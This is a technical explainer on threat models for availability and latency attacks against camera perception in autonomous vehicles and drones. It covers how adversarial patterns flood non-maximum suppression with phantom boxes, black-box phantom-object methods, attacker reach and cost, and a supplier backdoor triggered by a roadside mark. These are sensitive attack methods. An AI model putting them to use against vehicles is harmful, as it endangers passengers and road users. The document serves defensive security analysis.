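# Threat models for availability attacks on perception in autonomous vehicles and drones

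## What is an availability attack on a perception system?

An availability attack on a perception system is a deliberate attempt to delay, starve or stop the sensors and software that an autonomous vehicle or drone uses to detect its surroundings. It succeeds if the system's output arrives too late to use or never arrives. An integrity attack instead makes the system give a wrong answer on time, as when an altered stop sign is classified as a speed limit sign. Most research on attacks against machine learning concerns integrity. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks that slow neural networks down, argues that this work largely ignored systems in which a late answer is as bad as a wrong one.

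In *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026) divide a self-driving system into perception, planning and control, and point out that planning and control cannot work properly without reliable perception.

### One camera frame through the vehicle

*Rise of the Autonomous Machines* (Liu and Gaudiot, 2021) describes the pipeline of a level 4 vehicle, which drives itself within set conditions with no human standing by. Its cameras capture 30 frames a second, or one every 33 ms. Its radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, each deliver 10 readings a second.

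Before a neural network can use the frame, the vehicle's computer has to decompress it and scale it to the network's input size. Even this takes measurable time; *COLA* (2023), a study of the slowest responses in level 4 vehicles, lists image decompression separately. The detector then proposes candidate boxes, each a possible object with a position, a class and a confidence score. One pedestrian usually produces many overlapping candidates. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the best-scoring box in each cluster and discards the duplicates, which takes more computation as the number of candidates grows.

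The result is a list of objects in a single image, with no history. The tracker adds the history by predicting where every known object should be in each frame and matching new detections to those predictions. It opens a track for each unmatched detection and deletes tracks that have had no match for a set number of frames. The vehicle relies on these tracks for the pedestrian's speed and heading. The tracker needs a sequence of results, so image detection runs several times as often as planning in the vehicle that *Dataflow Accelerator Architecture for Autonomous Machine Computing* (2021) describes.

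Fusion combines the camera's detections with those from lidar and radar. The order of fusion and tracking varies between vehicles, and Liu and Gaudiot's vehicle fuses first, then tracks the fused objects. A prediction stage then estimates where each object will go, and planning chooses a path 10 times a second. Control turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands, which reach the vehicle 100 times a second.

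Each stage has a deadline, but for different reasons. Early in the pipeline, if detection takes longer than the gap between frames, frames pile up or the system drops some. *AutoCast* (2021), a cooperative driving system that uses lidar at 10 scans a second, completes its whole pipeline in about 80 ms, and the gap between scans is 100 ms. The remaining 20 ms is slack, the deadline minus the completion time (S = d − f); negative slack means a missed deadline. At fusion, the age of the data also matters, because an old camera result and a fresh lidar scan describe different moments. At the end of the chain, the system cannot wait. Liu and Gaudiot's vehicle must issue a command every 10 ms even if perception has not produced a result, in which case the vehicle effectively cannot see its surroundings.

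Yano and Azumi (2026), in *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems*, treat timing as a property of the whole path from sensor to actuator. The total delay along that path, called the end-to-end latency, needs its own bound even when every component meets its deadline. They describe one configuration of Autoware, an open-source driving stack, with a 20 ms deadline on localisation, a 100 ms timer for perception and a 30 ms timer for control. According to *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2025), which deals with high-speed driving, variation in end-to-end latency is harmful, as well as a high average.

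The harm from a slow perception pipeline also depends on what the controller does between results. In the system of *Beyond Planning* (2026), perception takes about 16 ms of a 50 ms cycle. When perception was cut to 5 results a second, driving performance collapsed if the vehicle held its last command, but barely declined if a fast controller kept correcting between results.

### Edge deployment

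All of this normally runs on a computer inside the vehicle, which engineers call edge deployment. The computer has a fixed processor and memory, and limits on how much power it can draw and how much heat it can shed. Several neural networks share it at once. Liu and Gaudiot list separate ones for images, for lidar, and for tracking and prediction, and they identify neural-network perception as a frequent bottleneck. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that limited memory often makes it impractical to keep several perception networks loaded on embedded graphics processors.

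An overloaded web service can rent more servers, but a car at a junction can't add computing power and has no time to send the work to a data centre. In 2021, Liu and Gaudiot put the share of missed deadlines at up to 30% when vehicles exchanged driving data over commercial mobile networks. Today's networks may do better, but a round trip over a radio link is poorly suited to tasks that must finish within tens of milliseconds.

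Sharing also makes timing hard to predict. Yano and Azumi explain that execution time varies with the scene, the state of the hardware and whatever else is running. A single worst-case figure is therefore far too pessimistic, while a safety margin added to the longest measured time may still be too small. They conclude that designers cannot rule out rare deadline misses and must provide a fallback, such as an emergency stop. An attacker therefore usually has no timing guarantee to break, and instead tries to make these rare misses common.

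Some newer driving systems replace much of the chain with one large model, and these can have no time to spare. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares six of them on a vehicle's own computer against a 1.2 s deadline. DriveVA's median inference time met the deadline with the vehicle parked. But the full time from the newest input frame to the finished plan exceeded the deadline for every plan, even without an attack.

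Drones face the same constraints with a smaller battery and less room for cooling. Many also use cameras to estimate their own position, and Liu and Gaudiot observe that the processing time for visual localisation often increases with the number of distinctive points in the image. A late result can then leave the drone without an up-to-date estimate of its own position, as well as of what is nearby.

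### Availability against integrity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains the reference vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. Its current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), defines an availability breakdown as deliberate interference with other users' or processes' ability "to obtain timely and reliable access" to a system's services. An integrity violation instead forces the system to perform against its intended purpose and produce outputs that suit the attacker.

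These definitions need two adjustments for vehicles. Vassilev and colleagues call it an availability attack when someone corrupts the training data so thoroughly that the model becomes useless on every input, but such a model still produces outputs on time. For a moving vehicle, it makes more sense to reserve the term for attacks that make outputs late or missing, and to treat prompt but wrong outputs as a loss of integrity. Vassilev and colleagues also leave attacks on the underlying computing platform to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. That is reasonable for a document about machine learning, but a threat model for vehicles should include these attacks, because a car can also lose perception when a rogue program takes over its graphics processor.

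Three cases show how well the line holds.

Blinding a camera with a bright light is an availability attack, of the kind known as sensor denial, because the attacker wants to stop usable data from arriving. The camera may still deliver 30 white frames a second, and the detector may promptly report that the road is empty. Taken alone, that report is an integrity error, but the attack is still classed as an availability attack because the attacker sought no particular answer. A light that hid one chosen pedestrian and left the rest of the scene readable would be an integrity attack.

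In the clearest case, a detector finds a pedestrian correctly but one second late. A monitor that checks only accuracy would miss the problem, a point Gu and colleagues make about latency attacks in general. At 50 km/h, the car travels 14 metres in that second, and the pedestrian moves too. If the planner treats the result as current, it will rely on a position that is wrong only because of the delay.

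When an attacker makes a car stop by causing its detector to report a false obstacle, the attack violates both integrity and availability. The detector gives a wrong answer, which is an integrity violation, and the passengers lose their ride, which is an availability loss. Violating the detector's integrity is the means, and making the vehicle unavailable is the goal. A threat assessment that records only the integrity violation will probably lead to work on detector accuracy and none on how easily a stranger can strand the car.

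### Four routes to lost availability

The first is sensor denial, in which no usable data reaches the software. Tsai and colleagues blinded the depth camera of a QCar, a small research vehicle, to test whether their monitoring would detect it. But their table of threats lists denial of service only under communications. For the perception layer, it lists spoofing and adversarial images, which result in wrong detections, phantom obstacles and missed hazards. Blinding doesn't fit neatly into any of those entries, which suggests that a threat list built around deception can easily omit availability.

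In a latency attack, the sensor works and the input looks ordinary, but the input's content makes some stage of the perception system do far more work than usual. The idea became widely known through sponge examples, which are inputs that increase a neural network's energy use or running time.

An availability attack on a perception system works differently from a network denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a server with traffic. A vehicle's camera sends the same number of frames, each with the same number of pixels, whatever is in front of it, so an attacker in the scene cannot send more data and can only change how much processing each frame needs. Gu and colleagues compare latency attacks to older attacks in which a short piece of text makes a program's pattern matching run extremely slowly. Limits on traffic volume or message size do not stop either kind of attack.

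The usual measure of the effect is the amplification factor:

AF = cost under attack ÷ cost on comparable normal input

Processing load can be measured in boxes, time or energy, and the choice of measure greatly affects how severe an attack appears. Gu and colleagues report that the most aggressive setting of the Groundswell attack raised the number of candidate boxes from 101 to about 19,000, a factor of about 188, while end-to-end latency rose from 15.2 to 41.4 ms, a factor of 2.7. A comparable normal input must be the same size and run on the same hardware, because otherwise an image that is merely large or crowded would count as an attack.

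A stage can also miss its deadline even when its own workload is normal, because something else has taken the resources it needs. Another program may occupy the graphics processor or the memory bus, or heat may force the processor to slow down. Mild versions of this can happen without an attacker. *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* warns that just logging the whole stack's data can interfere with its real-time execution.

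The remaining route is to trigger a safety response on purpose. Perception may run on time while the vehicle stays stopped, as with the false obstacle. Gu and colleagues cite Semantic-DoS, an attack on robots in which phrases of one to five tokens (words or parts of words) in the audio input made the robot halt, with success rates of up to 98.3%. They class this as "availability-adjacent" because it halts the robot without any demonstrated increase in computation, and they reserve the term latency attack for studies that measure or optimise computation, response time, energy or missed deadlines. That distinction is sensible for a survey of slow computation, but a threat model for the whole vehicle should include attacks like Semantic-DoS, because an operator whose delivery robot is stopped in the road has still lost its service.

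One route can lead to another, since a latency attack may cause a missed deadline that triggers an emergency stop. But they often leave different traces in a vehicle's logs. Sensor denial tends to appear as missing or featureless frames, and a latency attack as long processing times with unusually high object counts. Long processing times with ordinary object counts point to resource starvation. A triggered stop may appear in the logs without any timing fault.

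### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes who might attack a system, how, and with what result. For availability attacks on perception, it needs seven parts. The example below is a hypothetical pattern on a roadside board.

| Part | What it states | Roadside example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The loss the attacker wants | Late perception at one junction |
| Access | The delivery channel, or route by which the attack reaches the system | The scene in front of the camera |
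| Knowledge | What the attacker knows of the model and its settings | The detector's type and version |
| Budget | Money, time, attempts, and how conspicuous the change may be | Long preparation, then a cheap print |
| Persistence | How long the effect lasts | While the board is in view, plus the time the tracker takes to drop false objects |
| Target stage | Where the extra cost or the gap arises | NMS and the tracker |
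| Consequence | What the vehicle does as a result | Late braking, or a stop |

The attacker's goal and the attack's consequence need separate entries because they can differ. An attacker who wants a collision may only leave the car stationary, depending on the car's fallback.

The attacker's assumed knowledge is the part of published results that most needs careful reading. Vassilev and colleagues describe energy-latency attacks, their term for this family, as requiring only black-box access, meaning that the attacker can submit inputs and see outputs but knows nothing of the model's internals. That assumption suits a public online service, but someone at the roadside has no such access to a passing car. Gu and colleagues also report that early latency attacks were mostly white-box, meaning that the attacker had access to the model's internals.

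How long an attack lasts varies just as widely. A printed pattern stops working once it is out of view, apart from any effects that remain in the tracker. If the model itself has been tampered with, the fault is present on every later journey, and nothing in the images looks suspicious.

Gu and colleagues divide an attacker's budget into the one-time cost of developing an attack and the cost of each attempt, and they want failed attempts counted. Most papers report only the effect on the victim, so a defender can infer little about how likely an attack is from a large amplification factor alone. Even an expensive attack is possible, because someone determined to delay one particular vehicle once may be willing to pay for it.

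## What must an attacker be able to reach, know and afford?

An attacker can reach a vehicle's perception system through six channels. The easiest is open to anyone on the pavement, while the hardest requires access to the vehicle's own computer. Two attacks with the same measured effect can therefore pose very different risks. For example, Gu and colleagues point out that a roadside projector and a text request to an online service are not equally practical, even if both slow their target tenfold.

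### From the roadside to the processor

Anyone can alter the visible scene by hanging up a printed pattern or projecting light onto a wall, but this controls only how some surfaces look. Muller, Song and colleagues built a projector attack called DetStorm and describe its obstacles in *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception*. An attacker cannot put a pattern on the sky, other light sources compete with the projector, and the scene can change within a second as cars and people cross it. They also found that patterns computed from dark images worked only on dark surfaces, such as roads and shadows. The effect fades soon after the pattern leaves the camera's view. The attack can also leave evidence, because the pattern will appear in any frames the vehicle stores and a poster stays on the wall for an investigator to find.

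An attacker needs a few seconds beside a parked vehicle to reach the sensor's surface. A sticker on the camera lens affects every journey until somebody removes it. A maintenance check could look for the sticker, because it stays in the same place in every frame while the rest of the picture moves. It is unclear how well a sticker would work as a latency attack. Groundswell's developers proposed one but, as Gu and colleagues point out, tested the attack only on digital images and did not optimise the patterns for physical use.

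An attacker can reach perception through radio messages only if the vehicle accepts perception data from other vehicles, which is called cooperative perception. The attacker controls what these messages contain and can include data that no real sensor would produce. The effect lasts as long as the messages keep arriving, plus any time the vehicle needs to clear its backlog. A log of received messages would preserve evidence of the attack, although the sender may have used a false or stolen identity.

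Each camera frame passes through a cable, a driver program and software that decompresses and scales it before it reaches the detector. An attacker who controls any part of this path can change pixel values directly, including those in the sky. The attack does not depend on lighting or viewing angle, and it lasts as long as the attacker has access. The altered frames may look normal to a person, but comparing them with the camera's original output would reveal the changes if the vehicle had stored a copy.

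An attacker who tampers with the training data or the model file acts before the journey begins. Every vehicle that loads the model has the fault until the operator replaces or retrains the model. Since the frames look normal, the evidence has to come from the model. A tampered file no longer matches the developer's original, but if someone poisoned the training data, there may be no clean original to compare the model with.

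An attacker with access to the running computer can take processor time away from perception or corrupt the model in memory. *Bit Flip Induced Latency Attacks in Object Detection* (2025) presents an attack that flips individual bits of the model's stored values, and describes it as harder to detect than earlier attacks because it leaves the input data unmodified. Flipping bits this way requires physical access or a program already running on the same machine. Reloading the model normally clears corrupted values from working memory, but a malicious program may restart with the vehicle. Any traces will be in system logs, processor usage and timing records.

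### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the model's weights, the numbers set during training. With these, the attacker can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the number of phantom objects, and improve the pattern step by step. A grey-box attacker knows the model's architecture but not its exact weights. A black-box attacker knows neither, but can develop the attack on a substitute model and hope it also works on the target, send many inputs and study the outputs, or measure only how long the model takes to process each input.

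An attacker can sometimes get white-box knowledge without breaking into a system, because developers have published the weights of many popular detectors. If a manufacturer uses one of these detectors unchanged, anyone can download a copy. If the manufacturer retrains it on its own data, an attacker with the published weights has only grey-box knowledge. The difference matters because *Latency NMS Attacks*, an evaluation of published attacks in realistic settings, found that the attacks did not transfer even to other models of the same family.

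An attacker may also know one stage well and another not at all. Muller and colleagues mostly assume the attacker has white-box knowledge of the detector, which they suggest an attacker might work out from the vehicle's technical specifications. But they assume the attacker doesn't know which NMS method or tracker the vehicle uses, and designed their patterns to work across several.

An attacker at the roadside cannot query a passing car, but one with time to prepare could buy or rent the same model and experiment on it in private, so the expense would come before the attack. The attacker would see only how the vehicle behaves, such as whether it brakes late, unless they could also read its internal logs.

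### Phantom objects without knowledge of the detector

A black-box attacker who fails to create a phantom object can't tell whether the attempt nearly worked, because the detector discards its low-confidence candidates before it reports anything. *Steal Now and Attack Later* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gets around this by starting with picture fragments that detectors already recognise.

The attack has three stages. First, the attacker runs public photographs through a detector, which can be their own copy of any common model, and saves the fragments it recognises as objects. Even false detections are useful. Next, the attacker divides the target image into a grid, pastes fragments into cells where the victim's detector reports few objects, and runs that detector on the result to see which fragments it detects. At this point the image is an obvious collage. Finally, the attacker fades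 the fragments towards the original picture, keeping the changes that still produce detections and replacing those that stop working.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 100 images, with up to 4,000 queries per attack, and counted an attack as successful if the detector reported more than 20 additional objects. Success depended heavily on how visible the changes could be. When each colour value could change by up to 32 levels out of 255, the attack succeeded on 81–83% of images against YOLOv8, a widely used detector, and on 15–18% against Google's commercial vision service. Against Google, it succeeded on 11–12% at 24 levels and on none at 16 or fewer. At 8 levels, which researchers often treat as the limit for an imperceptible change, it succeeded on only 8–9% of images against YOLOv8.

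Microsoft's Azure vision service resisted the attack at every level. It discards objects smaller than 5% of the image, so an attacker cannot flood it with small phantom objects. A road vehicle would struggle to use the same rule because it would also discard distant pedestrians.

Chen and colleagues estimate that the attack's collection stage costs less than $3 in total, for about 500 images and less than an hour on a rented graphics processor. They estimate that each attack costs less than $1 on average, but give no itemised calculation. Google charged $1.50 per 1,000 requests, so an attack that used all 4,000 queries would cost $6.

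The implications for a vehicle are less clear. Chen and colleagues counted added objects and assumed that processing time rises in proportion, but they did not measure any delay. They added more than 20 objects, a modest number given that a busy junction can contain that many real ones. Each attack also produces only one altered image. At the upper limit of 10 seconds they allow for a request to Google, 4,000 requests would take 11 hours, while a vehicle's camera delivers a new frame every 33 ms. The study is good evidence that someone who knows nothing about a hosted service's detector can flood the service, but it doesn't show how a person at the roadside could slow a passing car.

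### If an attacker can alter pixels, why not drop the frames?

Most of this literature assumes that the attacker can change the image after the camera captures it. Of the 13 representative attacks on perception that Gu and colleagues tabulate, eight change the input digitally and only two physically change the scene.

In *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026), the attacker knows the detector's weights and adds a faint pattern to each frame. The pattern is kept out of the grey padding that software adds around the picture, because an attacker working through a real camera could not control that area. This restriction makes the test fairer, but the attacker still needs a way to write to the frame inside the vehicle.

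Anyone with that access could presumably also drop the frame, blank it or repeat an old one, all of which are simpler than designing an adversarial pattern and stop perception more reliably. Muller and colleagues make similar points about physical attacks. They exclude access to the victim's hardware because it would make the attack trivial, and they note that an attacker who can obscure most of the camera's view could cover the camera instead.

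A slowdown is usually considered harder to notice than dropped frames. A basic check for missing frames would trigger the vehicle's fallback within a fraction of a second. During a slowdown, frames still arrive at their normal rate, and the real objects can remain in the output. The attack in *Phantom Sponges*, for example, adds phantom objects that make individual frames take longer to process, and it aims to preserve the original detections. An attacker might therefore cause delays for much longer before anyone investigates, and the fault might pass for an ordinary performance problem.

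This reply holds only if the vehicle checks that frames arrive but ignores how old the results are. If it also checks the age of each result, it can detect any delay long enough to be dangerous. The measurements in *TrackFlood* illustrate this. With changes of up to 8 levels, a fixed pattern made the pipeline 1.09 to 1.47 times slower with the ByteTrack tracker, and no result missed the 33 ms deadline. With changes of up to 32 levels and a different tracker, the pipeline ran up to 13.54 times slower and missed every deadline, which even a crude timing monitor would detect.

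The reply also fails if the software abandons any computation that runs too long, because the slowdown then causes missing results, which the vehicle can detect as easily as missing frames. Some attacks can also be noticed because they reduce accuracy. Groundswell's most aggressive setting left the detector with only 18% of its original detections.

The reply is also weak because an intruder who wants to stay hidden has easier options. Delaying every frame by half a second and giving it a new timestamp would also pass a check for missing frames, and it requires no knowledge of the detector. An adversarial pattern makes more sense for an attacker with limited access, such as one who can add a fixed overlay to the image but cannot control when frames arrive. For most vehicles, digital experiments are probably more useful for measuring how far an image can overload each stage than for describing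 a likely attack.

### One-off cost and the cost of each attempt

Some attacks take a lot of computation to prepare but almost none to repeat. *TrackFlood* uses a universal perturbation, a fixed pattern computed once on recorded driving and then added unchanged to new frames. Other attacks need fresh computation for every image. According to Muller and colleagues, the Overload attack took 3 minutes per image and the earlier Daedalus attack took 22 to 39 minutes, far too slow for a moving vehicle. In their own projector attack, the attacker does most of the work in advance by building a library of patterns for roads, cars and buildings, then combines them on the spot.

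A simple formula brings the two kinds of cost together:

expected cost per success = D/k + c/p

Here D is the one-off development cost, k is the number of successes that share it, c is the cost of each attempt, and p is the probability that an attempt succeeds. For the attack on Google's service, D is about $3, c is at most $6, and p is between 0.15 and 0.18. If every attempt uses all its queries, failed attempts raise the cost of one successful image to between $36 and $43, which is still cheap but much more than $1.

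For a physical attack, c includes travel, setup and the risk of arrest, and p depends on traffic, weather and the vehicle's route. If preparation costs $40,000, each attempt costs $500 and one attempt in 20 succeeds (all invented figures), a single success costs $50,000 on average. If that success delays one car by one second, the ratio of damage to effort looks very low.

That ratio is a reasonable guide to the behaviour of an extortionist, who needs the income from many victims to exceed the total cost and can switch to a more profitable crime. It is little help in predicting the behaviour of someone who wants one particular passenger to crash, because that attacker needs only one success and will compare $50,000 with what the crash is worth to them. In their survey, Gu and colleagues argue that cost alone should not decide whether a threat to safety matters. A low ratio is a reason to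 expect few attacks, but not to leave the attack out of a threat model, particularly if a crash caused by a slow computer could pass for an accident.

### Four attackers compared

The table applies these considerations to four typical attackers. The costs are rough judgements and will vary with the vehicle and its protection.

| Attacker | Reach | Likely knowledge | One-off cost | Cost of each attempt | Duration | Likely traces |
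|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passer-by | The scene, or the lens of a parked vehicle | None, or a pattern that someone else published | Very low | A print and a few minutes | While in view, or until someone cleans the lens | The object itself, stored frames, witnesses |
| Nearby attacker with equipment | The scene through projected light, and radio messages if the vehicle accepts them | The detector's type, perhaps its published weights | Moderate to high, for equipment and testing | Hours on site and the risk of arrest | While the equipment operates within range | Stored frames or messages, witnesses |
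| Supplier | Training data, model file or software updates | White-box for its own component | Low in money, but the whole business is at stake | Almost nothing after delivery | Until the operator replaces the component | Differences in the model, development records |
| Intruder in the software | The data path, the model in memory and processor time | White-box if the intruder can copy the model | High, for finding and keeping a way in | Almost nothing while access lasts | Until the operator removes the intruder | System logs, processor usage, timing records |

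A passer-by who only wants to strand a vehicle may be able to do so by covering a camera or standing in the road, without any special pattern. More sophisticated attacks make sense for someone who wants the vehicle to keep moving while its perception lags.

These attackers can also work together. A supplier could train a model to process images more slowly only when a certain mark appears, and a passer-by could display that mark at a chosen junction. The passer-by would need no technical knowledge, and the model would run at normal speed in any test that did not include the mark.

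## How can an image slow down detection and tracking?

An image can slow a perception system by making the detector appear to have found more objects, which gives NMS and tracking more work. The detector's neural network does not get more work this way, because for a given image size it performs the same calculations and produces the same number of candidate boxes whether the road is empty or crowded. *Phantom Sponges* first tried to slow the network itself with the sponge-example method, which leaves fewer zeros among the network's internal values for the hardware to skip. This failed because, on most images, very few of those values were zero to begin with. The paper then targeted NMS, the step that follows the network.

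### NMS on a handful of boxes

One object usually produces several boxes because developers train detectors such as YOLO to match many candidates to the same object, as *Can't Slow me Down* (2024), a study of defences against latency attacks, explains. Suppose a detector has produced these six candidates from a street scene:

| Box | What it surrounds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A | Pedestrian | 0.92 |
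| B | Car | 0.88 |
| C | The same pedestrian | 0.85 |
| D | The same pedestrian | 0.70 |
| E | The same car | 0.60 |
| F | A shadow | 0.12 |

The software first drops every candidate whose confidence falls below a threshold. The usual YOLO default of 0.25 removes F. The software then sorts the rest from highest to lowest confidence (A, B, C, D, E) and keeps A.

The software then compares A with each of the other four boxes by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If A and C are both 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall, and C lies 10 pixels to the right of A, they share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so their IoU is 0.6. That exceeds the usual limit of 0.45, so the software discards C as a duplicate, and it discards D for the same reason. The two car boxes remain because they lie elsewhere in the image. B is now the best remaining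 box, so the software keeps it, compares it with E and discards E. After five comparisons, the list contains one pedestrian and one car.

Now suppose the five boxes are small and far apart. None overlap, so none are removed, and the software makes 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 comparisons. For n boxes the total is n(n − 1)/2. A hundred boxes need at most 4,950 comparisons, while 20,000 boxes can need about 200 million. So 200 times as many boxes can require about 40,000 times as many comparisons.

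In the worst case, each round removes only one box, and the comparisons from successive rounds add up rather than multiply. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Overload*, go through the steps one by one and find that the time grows with the square of the number of boxes. *Phantom Sponges* mistakenly calls the worst case factorial, which would be far worse.

They also find that discarding duplicates saves less time than the example suggests, because common NMS software for graphics processors still has to calculate the overlaps between pairs. They approximate the running time as

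T = s(|C|² + |B||C|)

where |C| is the number of boxes that enter NMS, |B| is the number that survive it, and s depends on the hardware. If almost nothing survives, the time is about s|C|². If everything survives, it is 2s|C|². So the degree of overlap can at most double the time, while doubling the number of boxes quadruples it.

The formula holds only for large numbers of boxes, because with few boxes fixed overheads take up most of the time and hide the growth. On a Jetson NX, a small computer for robots and vehicles, Chen and colleagues recorded 16.4 to 16.7 ms for ordinary images with 3 to 234 candidates. An attacked image with 4,098 candidates took only 18.7 ms, but one with 24,000 took 217.8 ms. All these times include running the neural network. A naturally busy street is therefore unlikely to slow NMS much, and an attacker needs thousands of phantoms to have any effect.

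### What the attacker optimises

YOLOv5 produces 25,200 candidate boxes for an image of the usual size, and the confidence filter normally rejects nearly all of them. The attacker only has to raise the rejected candidates' confidence above the threshold, without adding any boxes to the network's output.

A white-box attacker adjusts the image's pixels step by step to create phantoms, which are detections of objects that aren't there. *Phantom Sponges* and Groundswell both stop rewarding a phantom once its confidence has passed the detector's threshold. If that threshold is between 0.2 and 0.3, raising a phantom from 0.2 to 0.3 gives non-maximum suppression (NMS) one more box to process, but raising it further to 0.9 adds no work.

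Many attacks also make the phantoms small. Small boxes overlap less, so NMS discards fewer of them, and more of them fit in the image. Making all the phantoms the same kind of object, such as cars, can also slow NMS down. Older versions process each class separately, and one long list of boxes takes much longer to process than the same boxes split across many classes.

The attacker can also try to preserve the detections of real objects, but this conflicts with the other aims because the pattern then creates fewer phantoms. One method is to reward patterns that leave the boxes around real objects in place. Another is to leave the part of the image where real objects usually appear untouched. An attacker who doesn't care about being noticed can skip this and cause a longer delay.

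Ordinary visual noise doesn't slow detection this way. *Phantom Sponges* tested images with random patterns of the same strength as its attack, and non-maximum suppression (NMS) took slightly less time on them than on clean images.

### From Daedalus to Groundswell

Daedalus, the earliest attack in this line, was designed to make detection inaccurate rather than slow. It shrinks the boxes around false detections until NMS no longer filters them out as duplicates, which leaves the output full of objects that don't exist. In their survey of latency attacks, Gu and colleagues class Daedalus as an integrity attack that also exposes a weakness in NMS, and note that its developers demonstrated it with printed posters. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues, it gave NMS about 1,500 objects to process, a small load by later standards. It also needed a new pattern for every image.

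*Phantom Sponges* (2022) made delay the goal and added the same perturbation to every image. On unmodified driving images, about 80 candidate boxes reached non-maximum suppression (NMS), which took 2.2 ms. A perturbation tuned to preserve real detections raised this to 9,000 candidates and 13 ms, and the detector still found 77% of the original objects. A stronger perturbation that ignored the real objects produced 19,200 candidates and 37.1 ms, but the detector found only 18% of the original objects.

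The researchers then applied the stronger pattern to video clips on a laptop-class graphics processor. The time per frame rose from 24.7 to 62.2 ms, and the detector's output fell from about 40 frames a second to 16. Total running time rose from 12.3 to 31 seconds, which they describe as a 251% increase. The clips took about 2.5 times as long, so the actual increase was about 152%.

A pattern computed for YOLOv5 alone had no effect on YOLOv3 or YOLOv4, where 10 candidates or fewer reached NMS. A pattern computed on all three models together produced between 11,800 and 14,500 candidates on each. An attacker who is unsure which of a few detectors a vehicle uses could therefore compute one pattern for all of them, but this experiment gives no reason to expect it to work on a model outside that set.

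A successor, *Beyond PhantomSponges*, changed the part of the attack that shrinks the boxes so that they overlap even less. According to Gu and colleagues, it increased NMS time by up to 550% on a small version of YOLOv5.

Tracking how boxes overlap takes a lot of memory and computation, and it helps an attacker little if the number of boxes matters much more than their overlap. *Overload* therefore only raises confidence scores. It divides the image into a grid and changes the pixels more strongly in cells that contain few objects, and less strongly in cells that are already full or where no more phantoms will appear. On YOLOv5s, the small version of YOLOv5, it produced more than 20,000 phantoms in over 90% of images.

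Chen and colleagues timed the attack on the Jetson NX. With YOLOv5s, the median time per image rose from 16.4 to 217.8 ms, a factor of about 13. With YOLOv5n, a still smaller model, it rose from 11.5 to 128.9 ms, a factor of about 11. When they ran 1,000 images through a complete pipeline, the average time rose from 23 to 230 ms, which cut the output from 43.5 to 4.3 frames a second. Attacking only a quarter of the images still cut it to 12.3 frames a second.

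The same pipeline slowed much less on larger graphics processors. Its processing time rose by a factor of 3.4 on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor (from 16 to 54 ms), and by a factor of 5.6 on a 1080 Ti, an older desktop card (from 11 to 62 ms), compared with a factor of 10 on the Jetson. A slowdown measured on a desktop computer may therefore understate the effect on a small computer in a vehicle or drone.

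The number of boxes is clearly the main factor in NMS time, but overlap seems to matter more on some models than Chen and colleagues suggest. To test the effect of overlap, they changed the IoU limit so that NMS discarded either almost all the phantoms or none of them. With YOLOv5s the median time varied only between 200 and 245 ms, as their formula predicts. With YOLOv5n it was 52 ms at one extreme and 139 ms at the other, a larger gap than the formula allows, since the median images had similar numbers of candidates. *Phantom Sponges* also reports that smaller boxes increased NMS time when the number of candidates was about the same.

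Overload also ruins the detector's accuracy. About 44% of the real objects remain in the output, but the output also contains so many phantom objects that the standard accuracy score, which runs from 0 to 1, falls below 0.001. *Can't Slow me Down* treats this loss of accuracy as typical of latency attacks on detectors, so these attacks tend to damage integrity as well as availability.

*Investigating Stealthy Latency Attacks Against Camera-Based Object Detection Systems* (Xia, Gao and Shi, 2026) describes Groundswell, an attack meant to limit that damage. Vehicle cameras usually show sky at the top and road at the bottom, with most objects in between. In 2,000 driving images, the middle 30% of the picture contained more than 71% of the objects. Groundswell leaves a central band untouched and puts its phantoms above and below it. The attacker chooses what share of the real objects to protect,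 and the software adjusts the width of the band to match.

The table shows the trade-off that comes with that protection. The times are for the whole detector running on an RTX 3090, a desktop graphics card, and the percentages are the share of original objects that the detector still found.

| Detector | Normal time | Longest delay sought | Most real objects protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | 15.2 ms | 41.4 ms, 18% found | 24.0 ms, 64% found |
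| YOLOv8s | 12.8 ms | 18.2 ms, 21% found | 14.2 ms, 70% found |
| YOLOv11s | 15.3 ms | 20.9 ms, 9% found | 18.7 ms, 50% found |

Xia and colleagues use 30 ms as the limit for a highly automated vehicle. Only the version of the attack that hides most of the real objects exceeded this limit, and only on YOLOv5s. The protective version also stayed under 30 ms on two other desktop graphics cards. Gu and colleagues add that no single perception deadline applies to all highly automated vehicles, since the acceptable delay depends on speed, braking distance and many other factors.

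Groundswell's trade-off is hardly better than *Phantom Sponges*', which took 24.9 ms with 63% of the objects found in the same test. Groundswell is easier to prepare, needing about half the processor use and a fifth of the time per training round. That matters to an attacker with limited computing power or time, but the victim would notice little difference.

YOLOv8 and YOLOv11 slow down much less than YOLOv5, largely because they produce fewer candidate boxes. Gu and colleagues put the maximum at about 25,000 for YOLOv5 and 8,000 for YOLOv8. With a third as many boxes, NMS makes roughly a tenth as many comparisons. Most of the early results rest on YOLOv5, so they are a poor guide to how much an attack would slow a vehicle with a newer detector. EVADE, a later evaluation of NMS attacks, raises wider doubts about their practicality.

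Lighting also affects the attack. When Xia and colleagues darkened the test images moderately, an ordinary Groundswell pattern produced about 6,100 candidates instead of 15,500. A pattern they had trained on images of varying brightness produced about 9,600. Both tests were digital, and a real lens sticker would also be exposed to blur, glare and dirt.

### How the tracker's workload grows

Most detection software limits the number of boxes that leave NMS, and a common default is 300. This emission cap does not reduce the work inside NMS, because the software applies it afterwards. It does protect the tracker, which would receive at most 300 boxes from a frame even if 20,000 phantoms entered NMS.

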